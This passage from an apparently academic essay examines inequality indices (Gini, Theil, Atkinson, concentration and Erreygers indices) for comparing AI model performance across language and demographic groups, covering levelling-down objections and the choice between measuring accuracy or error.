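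C = 2 var(R) × β / μ

In Model A, with the poorest group at 0.60, the slope is 0.36. Dividing it by the mean and multiplying by twice the variance of the ranks, 0.156, gives the concentration index of 0.068. The slope has a more direct meaning because it is the rise in accuracy that the line predicts from the bottom of the ranking to the top. But it can mislead, since 0.36 is more than the actual gap of 0.30 and the line ends at an impossible accuracy of 1.005. A slope of zero also hides the same differences as an index of zero. Wagstaff and colleagues saw little reason to choose one over the other, and preferred the concentration curve mainly because it makes populations with different group sizes easier to compare.

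Comparing only the top and bottom groups is simpler still, but it ignores the groups in between. In data on long-standing illness from around 1981, the lowest social class had 2.65 times the rate of the highest in Britain and only 1.52 times in Sweden. Yet the concentration index, which is negative when illness is concentrated among the lower classes, showed more inequality in Sweden (−0.087) than in Britain (−0.071). Sweden's top two classes, nearly 30 per cent of its population, were much healthier than everyone else, which the ratio between the lowest and highest classes did not reflect.

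The same thing happens with language models. In Chen and Jumelet's results before post-training, the gap between the highest and lowest tiers is 35.5 points for TinyAya, a small model designed for wide language coverage, and 33.8 points for Qwen 3. The concentration index reverses the order, at 0.089 for TinyAya and 0.091 for Qwen 3. The gap depends on the seven languages in the top tier, whereas the index also reflects the 38 in the next tier, where Qwen 3 is five points better. The two index values are too close to rank the models firmly, but the example shows how much a gap can depend on a few languages.

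With only two groups, the index is the gap multiplied by the two population shares and divided by the mean, so evaluators might as well report the gap. They often reduce their data to two groups. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* merged three of the four income bands for patients' areas to compare low-income patients with everyone else. *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026) criticises a similar habit in research on fair ranking, where most algorithms require users to divide income or age into arbitrary bins. The concentration index can use each person's own rank, so it needs no cut-off.

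Correlations are the weakest substitute because they measure how consistently performance changes with income, not how much it changes. If Model A's poorest group scored 0.89 instead of 0.60, the correlation between score and rank would still be 0.77, but the concentration index would fall from 0.068 to 0.002.

How easy a summary is to understand also depends on its units. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, on household photographs like those in the 2019 study. When the names of objects were replaced with descriptions of what the objects are for, the slope of the score across income brackets fell from 0.004 to 0.002. Few readers could say whether that is a large change. The gap between richer and poorer households in recall, the share of the right images that the model finds, also shrank by a median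 of 6 percentage points, which anyone can understand. The concentration index has the same problem as the slope. If accuracy averages 75 per cent and rises steadily by ten percentage points from the poorest bracket to the richest, the index is between 0.02 and 0.03, which most readers would take for a negligible difference.

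## The case against judging models by an inequality index

A developer can bring every index described so far to zero by making Model A worse. Its four language groups score 0.60, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90. If the developer degrades the model until all four score 0.60, the Gini, Theil, Atkinson and concentration indices all fall to zero, even though three groups have lost a third of their accuracy and the fourth has gained nothing. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is the main reason to doubt that an inequality index is a sound basis for choosing a model.

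### Levelling down

The philosopher Parfit (1995) named the objection in *Equality or Priority?* and aimed it at egalitarians who think it bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. If they are right, removing inequality is always an improvement in one way, however it happens. Many people find this absurd, because it implies that blinding everyone who can see would be in one way an improvement, even though it would do nothing for people who were already blind.

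Parfit distinguished pure egalitarians, who care only about equality, from pluralists, who also care about how much benefit people get. Pluralists can agree that blinding people would be terrible overall. But they still have to say it would be good in some way, and Parfit objects to that claim.

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts the claim because he thinks undeserved inequality is unfair even when it harms nobody. He traces the objection to what he calls the Slogan, the principle that one situation can't be better or worse than another unless it is better or worse for someone. Temkin argues that the Slogan fails in other cases. For example, a policy that uses up natural resources may change which people are born. Future generations then have worse lives than the people who would otherwise have been born, but the policy isn't worse for them, because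 without it they would not exist. If the outcome is still worse, something besides the effects on particular people must matter.

Some egalitarians reply that levelling down is always worse overall. Parfit (2012) rejected this defence because a moral theory should also be right about which facts make an outcome better or worse.

Both philosophers would keep Model A as it is. Their disagreement matters more when the loss is small. Suppose a new version scores 0.60 for one group and 0.89 for each of the other three. It is worse than Model A for three groups and better for none, so on Parfit's view nothing counts in its favour. A pluralist who gives equality enough weight could prefer it, and it scores better than Model A on the Gini, Theil and Atkinson indices.

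The example assumes that each group's benefit depends only on its own score. If people use a model to write job applications, better service for one language group may leave another group with fewer interviews. Lowering the best scores could then help the worst-served group. Parfit treated such effects as a separate reason to value equality, as a means to something else.

Deontic egalitarians, in Parfit's terms, avoid the objection because they oppose unjust treatment and don't regard inequality as bad in itself. They can hold that a badly served group has a claim to be raised to the others' level but not to have the others brought down. An inequality index doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, because it falls whether the badly served group gains or the others lose.

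Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that their field has unintentionally adopted what they call "strict egalitarianism by default". Most researchers measure fairness only as a gap between groups, so their methods can only aim to close that gap.

The main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer. It has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients, so it misses a larger share of those who will develop the disease. The developers can flag more Black patients whose risk is uncertain, which catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. A gap in recall may remain when the false alarms reach an unacceptable level. The developers could still close the gap by moving some white patients from high risk to low risk. The system would then satisfy the fairness measure, but it would miss more cancers in white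 patients and find no more in Black patients.

Standard methods tend to equalize recall by raising it in one group and lowering it in the other, because they select the most accurate classifier that treats the groups equally. Changing a prediction that the classifier was unsure about reduces accuracy only slightly, and both groups have such predictions, so changing some in each group loses the least accuracy.

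Mittelstadt and colleagues tested this with Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit. They ran its introductory example on the Adult income data, using deeper decision trees, and enforced three fairness measures in turn. Each time, the disadvantaged group's result improved and the advantaged group's declined. An example from AI Fairness 360 showed the same pattern. These results are milder than the cancer example because one group gained each time, and the researchers concede that they had not settled whether the other group's loss was necessary. Zietlow and colleagues (2022), whom they cite, provide stronger evidence. They found that most fairness methods for computer vision made recall more equal by lowering average recall in every group.

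### Whether accuracy can be transferred

Mittelstadt and colleagues note that theories of distributive justice mostly concern goods that one person's use takes away from others. Accuracy is different, since correct answers in Danish do not leave fewer for Amharic. A sceptic can therefore ask what the transfer principle means for models.

The formal reply is that the principle only ranks lists, whether or not an engineer could turn one list into the other. An evaluator can compare two companies' models without knowing how either company could have built the other's.

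This reply is sound, but it applies only to lists with the same total, and training choices seldom keep the total constant. Developers do sometimes trade one group against another. A multilingual model has a fixed number of parameters and a limited training budget, so a larger share of Amharic text leaves a smaller share for other languages. A health service that can screen only a fixed number of patients faces a stricter trade-off, because giving a place to one group takes it from the rest. Even then, one group's gain need not equal the others' loss. Other changes involve no trade-off, such as post-training that lowered average accuracy in all four language tiers Chen and Jumelet tested.

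Suppose a new mixture of training data changes Model A's scores to 0.68, 0.86, 0.86 and 0.86. The worst-served language gains 0.08, and the others lose 0.12 between them. This is equivalent to two steps:

- The three better-served languages give up 0.08 to the worst-served one. This is a true transfer, and it lowers the Gini from 0.068 to 0.044.
- The same three languages lose another 0.04, which goes to nobody. The Gini falls again, to 0.041.

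The transfer principle justifies only the first fall in the index. The second step is levelling down on a small scale, but it also registers as progress on the index. Whether the new mixture is better overall depends on the degree of inequality aversion. Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent falls from 0.813 to 0.811 at an aversion of 1, but rises from 0.800 to 0.807 at an aversion of 2.

### How many people accept the axioms

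The axioms also may not describe what people mean by inequality. Amiel and Cowell (1992), in *Measurement of Income Inequality*, surveyed 1,108 students in the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany about this. According to Jancewicz's *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined*, the students had some training in economics but had taken no course on measuring inequality. They compared pairs of income lists, then judged the same principles stated in words, and could change their earlier answers.

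| Axiom | Agreed with it in the numerical questions | Agreed with it in words |
|---|---|---|
| Population principle | 58% | 66% |
| Subgroup consistency | 57% | 40% |
| Transfer principle | 35% | 60% |
| Scale invariance | 37% | 30% |
| Translation invariance | 17% | 17% |

The last two rows count only students who gave matching answers to two questions. Amiel and Cowell called the second axiom decomposability, but they tested it by adding the same two incomes to each of two lists and checking whether students still ranked the lists the same way.

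In the numerical question about transfers, students compared incomes of 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13 with incomes of 1, 5, 6, 10 and 13. The lists differ only by a transfer of one unit from the third person to the second, yet 42 per cent of the students thought it had raised inequality. When Jancewicz repeated the questionnaire with 132 Polish students, 38 per cent accepted the principle in the numerical question and 55 per cent in the verbal one. She then interviewed some who had given puzzling answers. Most had not noticed that the second list involved a transfer. Many had liked the even spacing of the first list, or had seen that the second left the poorest person further behind the next-poorest.

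The students' answers depended heavily on who gave and who received. *Does the Gini index represent* (Aymeric and Magdalou, 2024) collects the results of five later student surveys that used incomes of 2, 5, 9, 20 and 30. Depending on the survey, 54 to 80 per cent of students agreed that a transfer from the richest person to the poorest reduced inequality, and 33 to 58 per cent agreed that a transfer from the third-poorest to the second-poorest did. At most 26 per cent of students in any survey followed the principle in every question.

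Aymeric and Magdalou also ran their own experiment with 1,028 people chosen to represent the French population. Each compared 44 pairs of lists, including four simple checks in which one list was perfectly equal. The participants judged that a transfer had reduced inequality in 38 per cent of cases, that it had not in 20 per cent, and were neutral in the rest. The 448 who passed every check judged that inequality had fallen in 52 per cent of cases, but in less than 40 per cent when the transfer involved neither the richest nor the poorest person. The researchers estimated how much weight each of these 448 gave to each rank. The median person's weights were very close to the Gini's, but individual weights varied so much that the Gini described most people poorly.

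These results give reason to worry about how readers will understand an index. Suppose four languages score 0.50, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95, and an update brings the middle two to 0.75 each. Every index that obeys the transfer principle falls, even though the lowest score is still 0.50 and the gap between it and the next lowest has grown from 0.20 to 0.25. Many readers would not call that a reduction in inequality. In *Distributional Orderings and the Transfer Principle*, Amiel and Cowell (1996) point out that Pigou and Dalton had left several versions of the principle open, and suggest that the one economists adopted may not fit how people perceive inequality.

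The surveys are weaker evidence that the principle is wrong. In another part of the project, which Amiel and Cowell (1999) published as a book, 620 students judged whether a change would make a community better off. Only 47 per cent accepted the transfer principle when the question used numbers, and 33 per cent when it used words. However, only about 55 per cent agreed that raising one person's income, with nobody else losing, was an improvement. Anyone who rejects the transfer principle on this evidence would also have to doubt that such a gain is an improvement, which most alternatives to an inequality index assume. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, suggest that the respondents thought poor people suffer when others pull ahead. That is plausible for incomes but less so for accuracy, which none of these surveys asked about. Schokkaert and Tarroux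 also note that majority support doesn't make a view of justice right.

### Alternatives to an index

The table applies four other summaries to Models A and B and to the version of Model A that scores 0.60 for everyone.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Model A levelled down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-served group's score | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Average shortfall below 0.70 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.100 |
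| Priority-weighted average, aversion 2 | 0.800 | 0.806 | 0.600 |
| Mean and Gini | 0.825 and 0.068 | 0.825 and 0.076 | 0.600 and 0 |

The simplest alternative is the worst-served group's score. In *Pessimistic Evaluation*, Diaz (2024) recommends judging search engines and recommender systems by their worst results as well as their average, citing John Rawls's principle that a society should make its worst position as good as possible. The worst score satisfies anonymity and the population principle, but only the weak version of the transfer principle, because it ignores all changes above the minimum. For the same reason, it lacks the Pareto property, which requires a model to rank higher if it is better for one group and no worse for the rest. It neither rewards nor penalizes levelling down, so Model A scores 0.60 both before and after.

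In a 2021 competition for systems that rank text passages, 83 per cent of the entries tied on their worst result. Ties between whole language groups should be rarer, because that figure is for single queries, on which complete failures are frequent. Diaz's remedy is leximin, which compares the worst scores first, then the second-worst if those are equal, and so on. Leximin has the Pareto property and obeys the strict transfer principle. It can also change rankings considerably, and one system that ranked 6th by its average ranked 36th by leximin. But leximin allows no trade-offs, so it ranks scores of 0.61, 0.62, 0.62 and 0.62 above Model A's because the worst score is 0.01 higher.

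A minimum threshold follows from the sufficiency view, which holds that everyone should have enough and that inequality above that level is tolerable. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a similar rule for classifiers, requiring a minimum rate, such as recall, for every group. They call this "levelling up", because developers would meet the rule by improving performance for the groups below the minimum. Model B passes a threshold of 0.70 and Model A fails it, but both pass a threshold of 0.60, as does the levelled-down version.

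Counting the groups below the threshold violates even the weak transfer principle. If the threshold is 0.70, moving 0.05 from a group at 0.70 to one at 0.60 leaves both at 0.65, so two groups fail instead of one. The total shortfall stays at 0.10, which satisfies the weak principle. Neither measure is scale-invariant, and neither changes when a group improves above the threshold. Both suit tasks in which a model is dangerous below some level of accuracy, provided someone can justify that level.

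Parfit preferred to discuss a third possibility, the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He compared being worse off to breathing at high altitude, which would be just as hard if nobody lived lower down. On this view, a gain for a language at 0.60 has the same extra importance whether or not any other language scores higher. An evaluator can apply the view by converting each score to a value that rises more slowly as the score increases, then averaging the values, as Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent does. The resulting measure satisfies anonymity, the population principle, the strict transfer principle and the Pareto property, but not zero at equality, because it depends on how high the scores are as well as how far apart they are.

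In *Equality, priority, and compassion*, Crisp (2003) objects that the priority view can favour small benefits for people who are already well off. A language at 0.97 would have a stronger claim to improvement than one at 0.99, though few people would see any urgency in either. Temkin objects that the view isn't concerned with equality at all. Raising Danish from 0.90 to 0.99 while Amharic stays at 0.60 always counts as an improvement, so the measure gives no weight to an Amharic speaker's complaint about unequal treatment. He also reports Ingmar Persson's argument that the priority view conflicts with the Slogan as well. If so, the Slogan is no reason to prefer priority to equality.

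The last option is to report the mean beside an inequality index and keep only the models on the Pareto frontier, as Howard and colleagues did for face recognition. A model is on the frontier if no other model is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. This avoids having to decide how much accuracy to give up for more equality, but it doesn't remove levelled-down models. No model can have a Gini below zero, so the levelled-down version of Model A stays on the frontier unless another perfectly equal model has a higher mean. A frontier that treats each group's score as a separate measure does remove it, because Model A is better for some groups and at least as good for the rest. This second frontier uses only the Pareto property, so it can't rank Model A against Model B if B is better for one group and worse for another.

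### The index beside the mean

Defenders of the indices can reply that an index was meant to accompany the mean, not replace it. A Gini of zero looks much less impressive beside a mean accuracy of 0.60. Temkin's egalitarians likewise treat equality as one ideal among several, and Howard and colleagues warned against choosing an algorithm by its inequality alone. Even Mittelstadt and colleagues accept measures of equality as a warning that a system may be harming some groups, though they object to using these measures to decide which model to deploy.

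Combining the mean with the Gini answers the levelling-down objection only if the penalty for inequality is not too large. Multiplying the mean by one minus the Gini gives every group a positive weight, so making any group worse off lowers the result. But if an evaluator takes the mean and subtracts twice the product of the mean and the Gini, the best-served of four groups has a weight of −2/16, and a developer can raise the model's overall score by serving that group worse.

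The mean and the index can also both improve while one group loses. If Model A's scores changed to 0.75, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85, the mean would rise from 0.825 to 0.850 and the Gini would fall from 0.068 to 0.037, but the fourth group would be served less well. Mittelstadt and colleagues make the same complaint about reports that give only the gap between groups, because readers can't tell who gained and who lost. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing every group's score before and after the change, alongside the mean and the index.

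## Whether to measure accuracy or error

Accuracy can't exceed 1, so every accuracy score has a matching error rate. An evaluator can compute an inequality index from either one, and the two results can move in opposite directions. This choice doesn't arise with income, which has no upper limit from which to measure a shortfall.

Suppose a successor to Model A scores 0.80, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.97.

| | Model A | Successor |
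|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, worst-served group and others | 0.60 and 0.90 | 0.80 and 0.97 |
| Error, worst-served group and others | 0.40 and 0.10 | 0.20 and 0.03 |
| Gap | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Gini of accuracy | 0.068 | 0.034 |
| Gini of error | 0.321 | 0.440 |

The worst-served group gains 20 percentage points of accuracy, and the other groups gain seven each. The Gini of accuracy halves, but the Gini of error rises by more than a third, because the worst-served group's error rate falls by half while the others' fall by 70 per cent. The worst-served group's error rate goes from four times that of the other groups to 6.7 times.

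Any other relative index that obeys the transfer principle would also fall when computed on accuracy and rise when computed on error. Both versions of the model have one badly served group and three equal ones, so their Lorenz curves can't cross for either accuracy or error. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* (2013) describes the same pattern in disease rates. When rates fall for everyone, but by a larger percentage in the healthier group, the absolute gap can shrink while the relative gap grows.

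### One gap and two averages

The average gap between groups is the same for accuracy and error, because 0.90 − 0.60 equals 0.40 − 0.10. Only the mean in the denominator of the Gini index differs. Model A's mean is 0.825 for accuracy and 0.175 for error, so its Gini of error is 4.7 times its Gini of accuracy. For the successor, the ratio is 12.8.

The usual argument for scale invariance, that units shouldn't matter, applies equally to accuracy and error, so it doesn't help an evaluator choose between them. Raising every accuracy by 5 per cent is a real improvement, not a change of units. It takes Model A's scores to 0.63 and 0.945 and leaves every relative index of accuracy unchanged, but it raises the ratio between the highest and lowest error rates from 4 to 6.7. Someone who accepts scale invariance for incomes only has to believe that proportional growth leaves inequality unchanged, while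 an evaluator must also decide whether this applies to proportional growth in successes or a proportional cut in failures.

This choice is easy to miss, as an example from Speicher and colleagues shows. Two groups make up 70 and 30 per cent of the people whose true label is negative. One classifier has a false positive rate of 0.8 in the larger group and 0.6 in the smaller, and a second has these rates swapped. Speicher and colleagues gave each person a benefit of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a false positive, then computed the between-group part of generalized entropy at α = 2. They reported 0.06 for the first classifier and 0.04 for the second, and presented the difference as an advantage of taking group sizes into account.

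| Classifier | Rate in larger group | Rate in smaller group | Index of benefits | Index of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.062 | 0.0077 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.036 | 0.0096 |

The index gives the opposite ranking when it is computed from the error rates. The variance between the groups is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.0084 in all four cases, so the entire difference comes from dividing by the mean. Group sizes matter here only because they affect that mean. The first classifier makes more mistakes overall, so its average benefit is lower than the second's (0.26 versus 0.34) and its average error rate is higher (0.74 versus 0.66). Someone worried about minorities might well object more to the second classifier, which has the higher error rate on the smaller group.

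Dividing by different means causes some reversals, but the Theil index can also reverse the order of two models with equal means. Models A and B have the same mean accuracy, and therefore the same mean error. A is more unequal on accuracy (0.0133 against 0.0115), but B is more unequal on error (0.283 against 0.233).

This happens because the Theil index responds most to differences among low values, which belong to the worst-served groups when the index is applied to accuracy and to the best-served groups when it is applied to error. Model B's two strong groups have error rates of 0.05, half the 0.10 of model A's strong groups, and this difference has a large effect on the index for errors. An evaluator who chose the Theil index to give priority to badly served groups, but applied it to errors, would instead give priority to differences among well-served groups.

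The Atkinson index has the same problem in a more extreme form. At an aversion of 2, its value on error is 0.297 for A and 0.510 for B. At an aversion of 1 or more, a model that makes no mistakes in one language but some in another gets the maximum value of 1. The Gini and generalized entropy at α = 2 avoid these reversals when means are equal, so both rank A and B the same way on accuracy and on error.

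### The dispute in health economics

Health economists ran into this problem because they can measure either health or ill health. *On the measurement of relative and absolute income-related health inequality* (Clarke, Gerdtham and colleagues, 2002) compared Sweden and Australia on the eight dimensions of a standard health questionnaire. It computed the concentration index, which ranks people by income, for both health and ill health. The choice between them changed which country was more unequal on two of the eight dimensions. The choice did not change the order on any dimension with the generalized concentration index, which multiplies the ordinary index by the mean and so measures absolute inequality.

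*The bounds of the concentration index* (Wagstaff, 2005) addresses another consequence of the ceiling. For an outcome that people either have or lack, such as immunization, the concentration index can't exceed 1 − μ, where μ is the share who have it. If 90 per cent of children are immunized, the index is at most 0.10, even when all the children who missed out are the poorest. A low value may therefore reflect high coverage more than fair coverage. Wagstaff corrected for this by dividing the index by 1 − μ, so that its maximum is always 1.

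Erreygers (2009), in *Correcting the Concentration Index*, wanted an index that met four requirements:

- Moving health from a richer person to a poorer one lowers the index.
- Adding the same amount to everyone's health leaves it unchanged.
- Changing the scale on which researchers record health leaves it unchanged.
- Switching from health to ill health changes only its sign.

The index has to change sign when it measures illness instead of health because, if good health is concentrated among the rich, illness is concentrated among the poor. For scores between 0 and 1, Erreygers's index is 4μC, where μ is the mean score and C is the concentration index. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the richer half of the population scores 1 and the poorer half scores 0.

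The next table assumes that the badly served group is also the poorest.

| Index | Model A | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration index of accuracy | 0.068 | 0.034 |
| Concentration index of error | −0.321 | −0.440 |
| Wagstaff | 0.390 | 0.474 |
| Erreygers | 0.225 | 0.128 |

Both new indices give the same magnitude for accuracy and error, but they disagree about the successor. *When the technical is also normative* explains that Wagstaff's index equals the concentration index of attainment (here, accuracy) minus that of shortfall (here, error). For Model A, this is 0.068 − (−0.321) = 0.390, allowing for rounding. The error term's share of the total equals the model's mean accuracy, which is 83 per cent for Model A and 93 per cent for the successor. Wagstaff's index therefore behaves much like a relative index of error for a very accurate model, and much like a relative index of accuracy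 for one that is nearly always wrong.

In a comment on Erreygers's article, Wagstaff (2009) objected that the concentration index reflects a commitment to measuring relative inequality, whereas Erreygers's index inevitably measures absolute inequality. Wagstaff had never intended his own index to measure absolute inequality, but he conceded that it wasn't purely relative, which he thought was unavoidable in any attempt to deal with the bounds.

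Erreygers rejected the criticism in a reply in the same issue. *Measuring Socioeconomic Inequality in Health, Health Care and Health Financing* (Erreygers and Van Ourti, 2010) quotes his main argument, which is that the idea of a proportional change becomes ambiguous when a variable has an upper bound, because a proportional change in health is not a proportional change in ill health.

Erreygers and Van Ourti also gave an example against Wagstaff's index. Three people, from poorest to richest, have health scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and each then gains 0.2. The gaps between the scores stay the same, and the ratios move closer to 1. Erreygers's index stays at 0.178, but Wagstaff's rises from 0.185 to 0.278. Erreygers and Van Ourti argue that an index should not rise when absolute differences stay the same and relative differences shrink, and that Wagstaff's rises in this way whenever the mean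 is above one half.

The example is less damaging than it looks, because the relative differences shrink only when health is measured. When ill health is measured, the scores go from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the poorest person's shortfall rises from 1.7 times the richest person's to three times. Calling the rise perverse assumes that ratios of health matter and ratios of illness don't. Wagstaff (2011), in *The concentration index of a binary outcome revisited*, likewise complained that his critics had switched their attention away from relative inequality.

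The two indices also reach their maximum in different societies. Erreygers's index does so only when the richer half has perfect health and the poorer half has none. Wagstaff's does so whenever the richest share of people, whatever its size, has perfect health and everyone else has none. A model that works perfectly for the richest 99 of 100 equal-sized language groups and fails completely for the poorest would get the maximum of 1 on Wagstaff's index, but only 0.04 on Erreygers's. People who speak the hundredth language may feel that Wagstaff's index describes their position better, since the low score on Erreygers's reflects how few of them there are.

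When Kjellsson and Gerdtham (2011) applied the indices to yes-or-no health indicators from a European survey of older people, the choice of index changed how countries ranked. Many researchers ignore the ceiling. *When the technical is also normative* reviewed empirical studies published between 2015 and 2017, and 40 of them used outcomes with an upper and a lower bound. Only half of those acknowledged that the bounds can change the range of the index.

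### Which indices have the mirror property

An index has the mirror property if it ranks models the same way on accuracy and on error. No relative index that satisfies the transfer principle has this property, which can be proved by halving all of Model A's error rates, so that its accuracies become 0.80, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95. Every relative index of error stays the same, because the worst-served group still has four times the others' error rate, but every relative index of accuracy falls, because that group's accuracy rises from 67 to 84 per cent of the others'.

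*On the consistent measurement of attainment and shortfall inequality* (Lambert and Zheng, 2011) established this result for relative inequality and for all the documented compromises between relative and absolute inequality. Absolute inequality passes the test when all absolute indices agree. If one list of accuracies is less unequal than another by every absolute index, then its matching list of error rates is also less unequal than the other's by every absolute index.

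When absolute indices disagree with each other, some of them also give different rankings for accuracy and error. Lambert and Zheng (2010), in a lecture with the same title, set out exactly which ones don't. The first two results cover two classes of absolute index, and the third covers decomposable indices of any kind:

- An index of the form (1/n) Σᵢ u(xᵢ − μ), where u is strictly convex and twice differentiable and u(0) = 0, has the mirror property if and only if u(z) = u(−z) for all z ≠ 0.
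- An index of the form (1/n) Σᵢ ω(pᵢ)(xᵢ − μ), where the scores are in ascending order, pᵢ = (2i − 1)/2n and ω is strictly increasing, has the mirror property if and only if ω(1 − p) = −ω(p) for all p from 0 to 1.
- An index of the form (1/(nλ(μ))) Σᵢ [φ(xᵢ) − φ(μ)], where φ and λ are differentiable and φ is strictly convex, has the mirror property for n ≥ 3 and a variable ceiling if and only if φ(z) = az² + bz + c and λ is constant.

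The variance meets the first condition, with u(z) = z². The absolute Gini, which is half the average gap, meets the second, with ω(p) = 2p − 1. An index with u(z) = e^(−10z) − 1 is absolute but fails, because it gives much more weight to scores below the mean than to scores above it. Computed on accuracy, this index is 1.73 for Model A and 0.89 for Model B, while on error it is 0.61 for A and 0.89 for B.

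Lambert and Zheng conclude from the third result that the variance is the only decomposable index with the mirror property. Generalized entropy at α = 2 has the right φ, but it divides by 2μ², which isn't constant.

This conclusion is too strict for accuracy because it depends on there being "a variable ceiling". The maximum for life expectancy is debatable, so a health economist has reason to want an index that works for any ceiling. The ceiling for accuracy is always 1, so an evaluator can also divide the variance by μ(1 − μ), which is the same for accuracy and error. The resulting index is still additively decomposable. If each answer is either right or wrong, the index is the share of the variance in correctness that the language accounts for. This is 11.7 per cent for Model A, 10.8 per cent for Model B and 8.1 per cent for the successor.

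The mirror property is a drawback for anyone who cares most about the worst-served groups. Lambert and Zheng proved that no index in their first class can combine it with transfer sensitivity, the requirement that equal transfers count for more lower on the scale. The worst-served group is at the bottom of the accuracy scale but the top of the error scale, so transfer sensitivity gives it extra weight only when the index is applied to accuracy. The variance is not transfer-sensitive: moving 0.05 of accuracy from a group at 0.70 to one at 0.60 lowers it by exactly as much as moving 0.05 from a group at 0.95 to one at 0.85.

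Bosmans (2016), in *Consistent comparisons of attainment and shortfall inequality*, argues that this demand is excessive. On this view, the ranking should stay the same when researchers switch from attainments to shortfalls, but the formula need not. An evaluator could use e^(−10z) − 1 for accuracy and e^(10z) − 1 for error. Both formulas give Model A 1.73 and Model B 0.89, and both prioritize the worst-served group.

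This is a good answer to the technical problem. Any index of accuracy has a counterpart for error, which converts the error rates back to accuracies and then applies the original index. But someone still has to choose between the relative index of accuracy and the relative index of error, because each has its own counterpart and the two pairs disagree about the successor.

Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2025), in *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables*, keep the single formula and drop the choice between relative and absolute by dividing an index by the highest value it could have at the same mean. All maximally unequal lists then count as equally unequal, because taking from the badly off and giving to the well off couldn't make any of them more unequal. This is close to Martin and Gray's position on income, though the argument is stronger when there is a ceiling, because one person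 can't have all the correct answers in the way that one person can own all the money.

Their indices do have the mirror property, but the approach doesn't settle whether Model A's successor is more or less unequal than Model A. The normalized standard deviation falls from 0.342 to 0.284 for the successor. The Gini of accuracy, normalized in the same way, equals Wagstaff's index in this example and rises from 0.390 to 0.474. An evaluator who adopts the principle still has to choose which index to normalize.

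Permanyer and colleagues also proved that if an index always ranks models the same way by attainments as by shortfalls, it must give each model's attainments and shortfalls the same value. Suppose an index gave Model A's accuracies a higher value than its error rates, and a second model's accuracies were equal to Model A's error rates. The index would rank Model A as more unequal on accuracy. The second model's error rates would equal Model A's accuracies, so the index would rank the second model as more unequal on error. The two rankings can agree only if the index gives accuracies and error rates the same value.

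### Choosing between accuracy, error and the gap

Kjellsson, Gerdtham and Petrie (2015), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements*, describe the decision as a choice between three value judgements, which treat inequality as absolute, relative to attainment or relative to shortfall. Adopting an index with the mirror property also involves a value judgement because, as *When the technical is also normative* points out, it means choosing to treat health and ill health as equivalent.

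Relative error suits systems that rarely fail but do harm when they do. GARBE uses error rates for face recognition, where one algorithm in the audit had a false match rate about fifty times as high for one group as for another. The Gini of the corresponding accuracies would be less than 0.001, which would hide the difference. High overall accuracy does not help the people an algorithm misidentifies. Howard and colleagues cite three wrongful arrests involving face recognition, all of Black men, that were reported in the United States in the summer of 2020.

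Even here, the harm depends on how often people use the system. With a million comparisons per group, that algorithm would produce about 10 false matches in one group and 500 in the other. With a hundred comparisons per group, there would probably be none in either.

Relative measures of error are also easily distorted when accuracy is close to its maximum. Suppose 3 per cent of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, so that a perfect model would score 0.97. The successor's three better-served groups would then have no real errors, and the Gini of error would rise from 0.440 to 0.750, the maximum for four groups. The gap would still be 0.17. Chance can also produce a large Gini of error when failures are rare, as it probably did in part of the voice recognition results.

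Relative accuracy makes more sense when a correct answer benefits people, much as income does, and a wrong one leaves them roughly where they were. Suppose a model can solve 8 per cent of difficult programming problems described in English and 2 per cent of those described in Amharic, and users can check each solution by running it. English speakers get four times as much from the model. The Gini of accuracy is 0.30, but the Gini of error is only 0.016, because the model fails on more than 90 per cent of the problems in both languages.

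Relative accuracy has its weakness when mean accuracy is high. At the successor's mean of 0.9275, the Gini of accuracy can't exceed about 0.07, even if the model serves some people perfectly and others not at all. Part of the fall from 0.068 to 0.034 therefore comes from the higher mean, and a developer shouldn't present all of it as a fairer distribution.

An absolute index is the natural choice when neither accuracy nor error has priority, as with a medical model whose correct answers help patients and whose wrong ones hurt them. A gap of 0.17 means that 17 more people in every hundred get a wrong answer and 17 fewer get a right one. An absolute index is also the easiest to use when comparing the benefits of an improvement with its cost.

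Absolute indices, however, are affected by the level of performance. Permanyer and colleagues followed immunization against hepatitis B between 1990 and 2012, when average coverage across countries rose from near zero to about 90 per cent. The coefficient of variation fell throughout, but the standard deviation rose until coverage was about halfway and then fell. The standard deviation of scores might follow the same curve as successive models improve on a new multilingual benchmark, because scores that are all near 0 or all near 1 can't be far apart. Absolute inequality could therefore rise and then fall without any language changing rank.

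The choice between accuracy and error depends on how people would fare without the model. If the people it fails are no worse off than they would be without it, the evaluator should measure accuracy. If they are worse off, and success only gives people what they would have had anyway, error is the better measure. Evaluating a translation model can require both, because a mistranslated restaurant review wastes a minute, while a mistranslated dosage can injure someone.

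Sometimes the evaluator doesn't need to choose between accuracy and error. Suppose an update raises the scores of Model A's three better-served groups from 0.90 to 0.97. The table shows the score that the worst-served group, which starts at 0.60, must exceed for inequality to fall.

| Measure | Score to pass |
|---|---|
| Relative inequality of accuracy | 0.647 |
| Absolute inequality | 0.670 |
| Relative inequality of error | 0.880 |

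The successor, at 0.80, passes the first two tests and fails the third. For the Gini, this order of strictness holds whenever mean accuracy rises. A lower Gini of error then implies a smaller average gap, which implies a lower Gini of accuracy. A developer who shows that an improved model has a lower Gini of error therefore doesn't have to defend a choice between the three tests. When mean accuracy falls, the order reverses and the Gini of accuracy becomes the strictest test.

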